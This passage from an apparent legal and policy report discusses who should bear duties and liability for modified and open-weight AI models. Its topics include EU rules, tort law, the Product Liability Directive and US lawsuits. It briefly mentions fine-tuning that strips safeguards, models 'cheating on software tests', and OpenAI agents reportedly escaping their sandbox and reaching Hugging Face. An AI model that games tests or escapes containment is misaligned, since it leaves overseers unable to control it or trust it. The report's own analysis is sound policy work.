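### Regulating the modifier, the original developer or neither

The EU test places duties on a few modifiers. Williams and colleagues consider a wider range of policies: regulating modifiers directly, requiring the original developer to guard against modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and tort law (the law on compensation for harm).

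Regulating the firms that modify models lets an authority act directly against the firm that made a dangerous change. Even a simple duty to register would help governments learn who modifies powerful models and how. The main drawback is the number of firms. By early 2025 the Hugging Face platform hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. An authority could not inspect every firm, and small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules. A firm that can access a model only through an API may also be unable to find or repair the damage its changes have done.

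Placing duties on the original developer keeps the number of regulated companies small. The laboratory could test how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, screen customers' data, refuse suspicious customers and forbid certain changes. Many laboratories already do some of this. But a laboratory that is responsible for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones or store customers' data long enough to compromise their privacy, and it may still miss harmful changes. One rule that Williams and colleagues mention would block or check fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original compute, so it would miss the 1% modification. If only the laboratory has duties, the authority cannot act directly against a customer that gets past the laboratory's controls.

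Laboratories can also leave a margin for error by releasing a model only if it would remain safe after likely modifications. It is hard to know how large this margin should be. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

Voluntary guidance is quick and needs no new legislation. It could help a small firm demand information from its supplier. But a firm in a hurry can ignore guidance, and someone who wants a dangerous model will. Tort law can deal with harms that legislators didn't foresee, but only after they happen, and a victim may struggle to prove which company's training caused the harm.

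Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now, and that any rules for original developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. They also recommend that governments watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate a small group of modifiers if the guidance and developer rules prove insufficient.

Their sketch of that group is more useful than the one-third test. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk. That reason might be a warning from the laboratory, a clear improvement on dangerous tasks or the use of a large amount of compute. The modifier would register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that the modifier had reduced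 it. A firm that deliberately removed a regulated model's safeguards with 1% of the original compute would therefore be covered.

Accidental weakening of safeguards remains a problem, because a firm that never retests its model after fine-tuning may have no reason to believe anything is wrong. The developer could supply a short safety test for customers to run before and after fine-tuning. If the modified model answered requests that the original refused, the firm would know that the safeguards had weakened and could no longer claim it didn't.

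### What aircraft rules suggest

Williams and colleagues compare AI models to aircraft. In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate showing that it meets safety rules. To change a certified design, for example by adding winglets to save fuel, a company must obtain a supplemental type certificate. It has to test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, because even a sound part can make a particular aircraft unstable. Minor changes face lighter rules, and a very extensive redesign may need an entirely new type certificate.

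Aviation authorities classify a change to an aircraft as minor if it doesn't appreciably alter the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or operation, no matter how many hours a mechanic spent on it. The one-third test is closer to counting the mechanic's hours. An AI rule modelled on aviation would require little from a firm that taught a model a new writing style, even if the training was expensive, and much more from a firm that removed a model's safeguards in an afternoon.

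The comparison has limits. People who modify aircraft start from a design that an authority has approved, while none of the frontier laws in the EU or the three American states requires a model to be approved before release. Engineers can also predict the effect of adding a winglet far better than anyone can predict the effect of fine-tuning. And an authority can ground an unsafe aircraft, but it cannot withdraw every copy of a model that strangers have already copied.

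### When anyone can download the model

Open weights weaken all three policies, though not equally. Once the original developer publishes the weights, it cannot screen later users, monitor what they do, restrict further training of the model or recall the copies. Its licence can forbid people to remove the safeguards, but the developer will rarely find out who has done so. Williams and colleagues accept that many duties on original developers would be impractical for open models.

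Before release, the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, have testers try to remove the safeguards, and assess what the model could do without them. If the result is unacceptable, it can keep the weights private. These precautions matter more for an open model than for one offered through an API, where the developer can still correct a mistake for all its customers.

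Duties on modifiers work for identifiable businesses, such as a software firm that fine-tunes an open model for hospitals, because regulators can find, inspect and fine them. Such a firm is also better able to test and repair its model than a firm with only API access, because it has the weights. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from food law, which requires businesses to know who supplied each product and whom they sold it to. If modifiers recorded which model they started from and what they changed, an authority investigating an incident could trace the fault and warn others who used the same model.

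Criminals will not keep such records or follow guidance, and a victim can hardly sue someone anonymous. The developer's decision to release an open model may therefore be the last point at which the law can control the model itself to prevent deliberate misuse. Platforms that host the weights could remove a dangerous version, though copies would remain elsewhere. Williams and colleagues leave open whether such platforms should have duties of their own.

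### The EU's open-source exemption

Under the AI Act, developers of some open models have fewer duties than other model providers. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for firms that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the weights alone reveal little about the data or how the developer handled copyright.

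Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without payment, and its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires special permission once a product has a certain number of users. The developer may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular users.

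The exemption exists because open models support research and innovation, and because publishing the weights and accompanying information already provides a good deal of transparency. The second reason is only partly convincing for the software firm. The firm can run the model on thousands of past cases, which is more useful than reading about it, but it cannot learn from the weights that the developer's own tests found weak results on rare symptoms. A short statement of known limits would take the developer little effort, and the exemption could still have required one.

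The developer of a model with systemic risk owes the same duties whether or not the model is openly licensed, though some of these duties are hard to apply to open models. The developer may learn of an incident only from the news, and has little reason to guard weights that anyone can download. Safety therefore depends mainly on testing before release.

Developers can also try to stay out of the European market by clearly ruling out the use of their models in the EU. If a firm outside the EU receives a model on those terms and sells a product containing it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. The firm might then have to summarise training data it has never seen. Small firms should check whether a free model's terms rule out EU use before they build on it.

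### Whether the original developer should owe more

The best argument for stricter duties on developers of open models is that release cannot be undone. A laboratory that relies on refusals to make a model safe knows that others can remove them cheaply, so it should judge an open model as if its refusals were already gone. A modifier below the one-third threshold may have no model-provider duties, so the original developer may be the only organisation legally required to consider the danger. It also has the experience and computing power to test the model properly.

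However, the developer cannot foresee every change to its model, and it seems unfair to hold it responsible for conduct it can neither see nor stop. If the law held it responsible for all later uses, its safest response would be to publish nothing, which would set back open research. Downstream developers also find and repair faults. For example, a security company might adapt an open model to defend networks.

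The danger a release adds also depends on what people can already download. If a model is no more capable than others whose weights are public, withholding it would protect very few people. This argument is weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, and it can be abused, since each developer can cite the previous developer's release to justify its own.

A duty that applied only before release would avoid most of these objections. The developer would test the model with its safeguards removed and with the improvements a competent modifier would probably try, compare the result with models already available, and publish the weights only if the added risk was acceptable. It would not have to monitor strangers afterwards. Signatories of the EU's Code already test versions with few safeguards where appropriate, so most of the extra cost would fall on developers who have not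 signed it. Such tests would rarely be worth their cost for models well below the systemic-risk threshold, and a university group that publishes a small model should not have to run them.

This duty would still not cover improvements that nobody has invented yet. An open model that seems harmless in 2026 may become more capable in 2028 if someone finds a better way to fine-tune it or connects it to new tools. The developer could warn users and share what it knows with the authorities, but it could not withdraw the model.

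## Liability as a support or a substitute for duties

Instead of imposing statutory duties, legislators could leave harm from AI to the courts. A patient harmed by a bad triage rating can sue, and the prospect of paying damages should make other companies more careful. Legislators would not have to decide in advance which precautions the laboratory, the software firm and the hospital should each take. A court can also examine the facts of a case in more detail than any legislature can foresee. But the patient has to find the right defendant, prove what happened and collect the money.

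### How courts divide a loss

Negligence law makes a party pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The patient might show that a careful hospital would have had a nurse check the rating, and that the nurse would have caught the error in time. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, and in its strict form the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She would have to show, for example, that the triage product was unsafely designed or lacked an adequate warning about unusual heart symptoms.

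Under comparative fault, the court assigns a percentage of the blame to each party responsible for a patient's injury, such as a software firm and a hospital. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full damages from either of them, and whichever pays can then claim the other's share.

Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, and the court finds the software firm 70% at fault and the hospital 30%.

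| Who can pay | Patient recovers under joint and several liability | Patient recovers under fault shares alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only the hospital | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Only the software firm | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |

If the software firm is bankrupt, the hospital must pay $700,000 more than its share under joint and several liability. That is hard on the hospital, but it chose the supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance, while the patient could do neither. US states differ on whether to apply joint and several liability, and under Colorado's new rule for AI discrimination suits, each defendant pays only in proportion to its fault.

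The choice of liability rule matters more in AI than in many industries because a start-up often stands between a rich laboratory and a rich customer. Under joint and several liability, a laboratory that was 5% at fault might have to pay all the damages. This would give laboratories a reason to check their customers carefully, but also to turn small ones away.

### Whether a general-purpose model is a component

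The laboratory did not make the triage product, so the patient may have to sue it as the supplier of a component. Many American courts follow a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Supplying a sound component to a firm that builds a defective product does not by itself make the supplier liable.

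A laboratory could argue that its model is like a general-purpose switch, which is not defective just because someone installs it in an unsuitable machine. That argument is fairly strong if the model is weak at triage, since the laboratory may never have offered it for that use. It is much weaker for a fault that would harm almost any customer, such as cheating on software tests. The comparison also fails when the laboratory runs the model on its own computers, because it can change the model after the sale.

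If the laboratory's engineers helped the software firm fine-tune the model for emergency departments, the patient could argue that the laboratory took a substantial part in the integration. The rule therefore gives laboratories a reason to avoid working closely with medical customers, who may need their help most. A statutory duty to share information, like the one in the EU's AI Act, counters that incentive.

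One American case came close to resolving the question. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claim against Google as a component maker go ahead because she alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology and supplied computing services fitted to Character.AI's needs. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough.

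The judge decided only that these allegations would be sufficient if true. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and other suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case, so no trial tested the theory (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

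### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable without fault for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Software counts as a product. A recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* lists AI systems among the examples of software, whether a company sells them alone or builds them into something else.

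A component can be intangible, so the model inside the triage product should count as one. The patient could sue the software firm as the manufacturer and the laboratory as the maker of a defective component, and either could be liable for the whole loss. The laboratory would have a defence if the fault lay in the firm's design or instructions. The hospital is not a manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue it under national negligence law.

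Under the directive, a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it to others, takes on the manufacturer's liability. It can avoid that liability if the defect is in a part that its change did not affect. DataGuidance explains that the same principles apply when the modification comes from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning. The directive has no compute threshold, unlike the Commission's one-third test for modified models. Where product safety law sets no threshold, an unforeseen change can be substantial if it alters the product's performance or purpose and raises the risk. Fine-tuning could therefore be a substantial modification even if it uses little compute.

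The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for free would therefore not be liable under the directive, but a software firm that sells a triage product containing the model would be.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can rebut either presumption. Statutory duties therefore make lawsuits easier to win. But the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses do not start until December 2027, so in the directive's first year a patient will have fewer breaches to cite, unless the triage product is also a medical device.

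Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive does not by itself create claims between private parties, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline might have to rely on the old law. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless they are later substantially modified (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Patients at two hospitals that bought similar triage products a month apart could therefore have different rights.

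The revised directive does little for a rejected job applicant, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law. Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to revive the idea, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. The comparison fits physical injuries, which the revised directive already covers, but people who lose a job or a loan still need a new law.

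### What American courts have decided so far

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a company that sells hiring tools can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who had applied for jobs at many employers that use Workday's software, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday argued that it only supplied software. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated rejecting some applicants and recommending others to it.

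On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims later added to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let proceed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment history. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

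Vendors can no longer assume that only the employer will be sued. But Lin has not decided whether Workday discriminated, and she has not had to divide fault between Workday and an employer because Mobley sued only Workday.

The largest group of chatbot cases is in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated 12 lawsuits in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave information about self-harm. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 suits by 1 December. A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case strict product liability would not apply and the plaintiffs would have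 to prove negligence.

In Garcia's case, the Florida judge partly answered the same question. She treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction would complicate the triage patient's claim. A missing alert for chest pain is plainly a design fault, but a company could argue that a wrong rating is just information.

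Other suits concern what a developer must foresee. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a California case closer to the triage example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

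These cases are weak evidence that courts can divide responsibility along the value chain. OpenAI both trained the model and offered the chatbot directly to the public, so there was usually no separate deployer, such as a hospital or software firm, to share the blame. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) also lists Microsoft as a defendant. The cases are also slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, his lawyers were still arguing over which claims could proceed, and companies may release several generations of models in that time.

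### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The federal bill would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers for unsafe design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, contrary to its intended use. A hospital might be liable under this rule if it used the triage ratings to send people home against the instructions, but probably not if it merely stopped having nurses check the ratings. In that second case, the patient would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The bill therefore covers both roles but gives developers a much larger share of the liability.

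The Act had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Contracts between firms

Companies can rearrange these costs among themselves through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose a court orders the laboratory to pay the patient $200,000, but its contract requires the software firm to reimburse the laboratory for any such award. The patient can still collect from the laboratory because she never signed the contract, and if the firm is bankrupt, the laboratory bears the cost.

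Indemnities can be useful, for example when they move a cost to a firm with better insurance, but they can also move it away from the company that could have prevented the harm. A developer that expects its customers to pay for harm caused by its model's faults has less reason to fix those faults.

Customers who do sign are in a weaker position than the patient. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The revised EU directive would not help such a client in Europe. It makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, but not for lost money.

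### Enforcing general consumer law

Public authorities can also use older laws, without waiting for an injured person to sue. In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects that it may face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

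The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which predates AI by decades. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

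States are bringing similar cases. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June under its own deceptive practices law. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's general unfair competition law. Their complaint, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), seeks court orders rather than damages and cites the escape of OpenAI's agents.

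General law can thus reach conduct that California's SB 53 apparently did not, including the July hack. But a law against deception works best when a company has made a definite claim, so on its own it may lead companies to write less about safety. The frontier laws help prevent this by requiring developers to publish statements that an authority can check.

### Where lawsuits are enough

Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, and it avoids the cost of supervising those who never cause harm. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI laboratories know their models better than regulators do, but they may also cause harm that they cannot pay for or that nobody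 traces to them.

Lawsuits may be enough when a known person is seriously injured, good records exist and the company responsible can pay. The epilepsy case might qualify if the woman's conversations survive and support her parents' account. Disputes between businesses are often even easier to resolve this way. A bank that loses money because of a faulty scoring tool has a contract, lawyers and its own records, so a statute would add little to its protection, but the same is not true of the customers it rejected.

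When victims rarely sue, even a rich company has too little reason to take care. Suppose fixing a model would cost $30 million and prevent $60 million of harm. If victims recover only a fifth of their losses, because most never learn that AI was involved, the fix saves the company only $12 million in damages. A company that considered only its own costs would not make the fix.

Harm spread thinly is even harder for courts to handle. In the earlier example, an update raises the number of missed heart attacks across 1,000 hospitals from 2,000 a year to 3,000. If nothing distinguishes the extra cases, each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the update harmed her. Civil courts generally require proof that the update more likely than not caused the harm, so all 3,000 patients could lose although the update harmed 1,000 of them. If the total had risen to 5,000, the chance would be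 60%, and all 5,000 could win, including 2,000 whom the update did not harm.

An expert could separate the cases by running the old and new versions of the model on each patient's symptoms and seeing which ratings changed. This is possible only if the laboratory has kept the old version and the hospitals have kept their logs, which they are more likely to do if a statute requires it.

The case for duties is clearest for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic it helped to cause. Lawsuits also do little about near misses, because nobody can sue until someone has suffered a loss. When OpenAI saw its models escape their sandbox in May 2026, nobody outside the company had a loss to sue over until the agents reached Hugging Face.
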